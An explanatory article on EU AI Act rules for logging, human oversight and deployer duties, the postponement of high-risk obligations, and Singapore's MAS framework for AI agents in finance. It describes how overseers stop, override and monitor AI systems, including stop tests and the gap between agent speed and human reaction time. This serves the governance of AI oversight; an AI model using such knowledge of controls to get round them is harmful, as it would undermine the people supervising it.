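*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified the results. The article doesn't require other logs to identify the people involved, and it doesn't expressly require a record of every refusal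 or halt.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints, repairs and who owned the final decision. These records would be useful, and an override could well be relevant to identifying a risk. But the proposal is an interpretation of Article 12, which contains no such list.

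According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop that leaves a customer database half updated would probably fail this requirement, so an evaluator should check the effects of a stop as well as how long it takes. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

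Article 26 covers deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties, among others:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Suspend use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if there is reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.
- Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
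- Tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

Deployers must also carry out an impact assessment where data protection law requires one. The six-month minimum doesn't give an employer a general right to keep every recorded decision indefinitely.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the professional privacy association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. Companies need to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A stop test with the person on duty would supply much of this evidence.

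None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The grace period in Article 111(2) may also apply to providers with systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period.

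### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record for each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. This is closer to a log of permission decisions than anything in Article 12. But SAFR creates no legal duty. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

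According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, SAFR starts from the premise that agents in finance increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Before paying for a full monitoring arm, an evaluator at a bank should therefore measure how long an overseer takes to notice a bad payment and press stop. If payments become final in two seconds and people need ten, the stop control can prevent later payments but not the first. Preventing the first would require approval in advance or an automatic limit.
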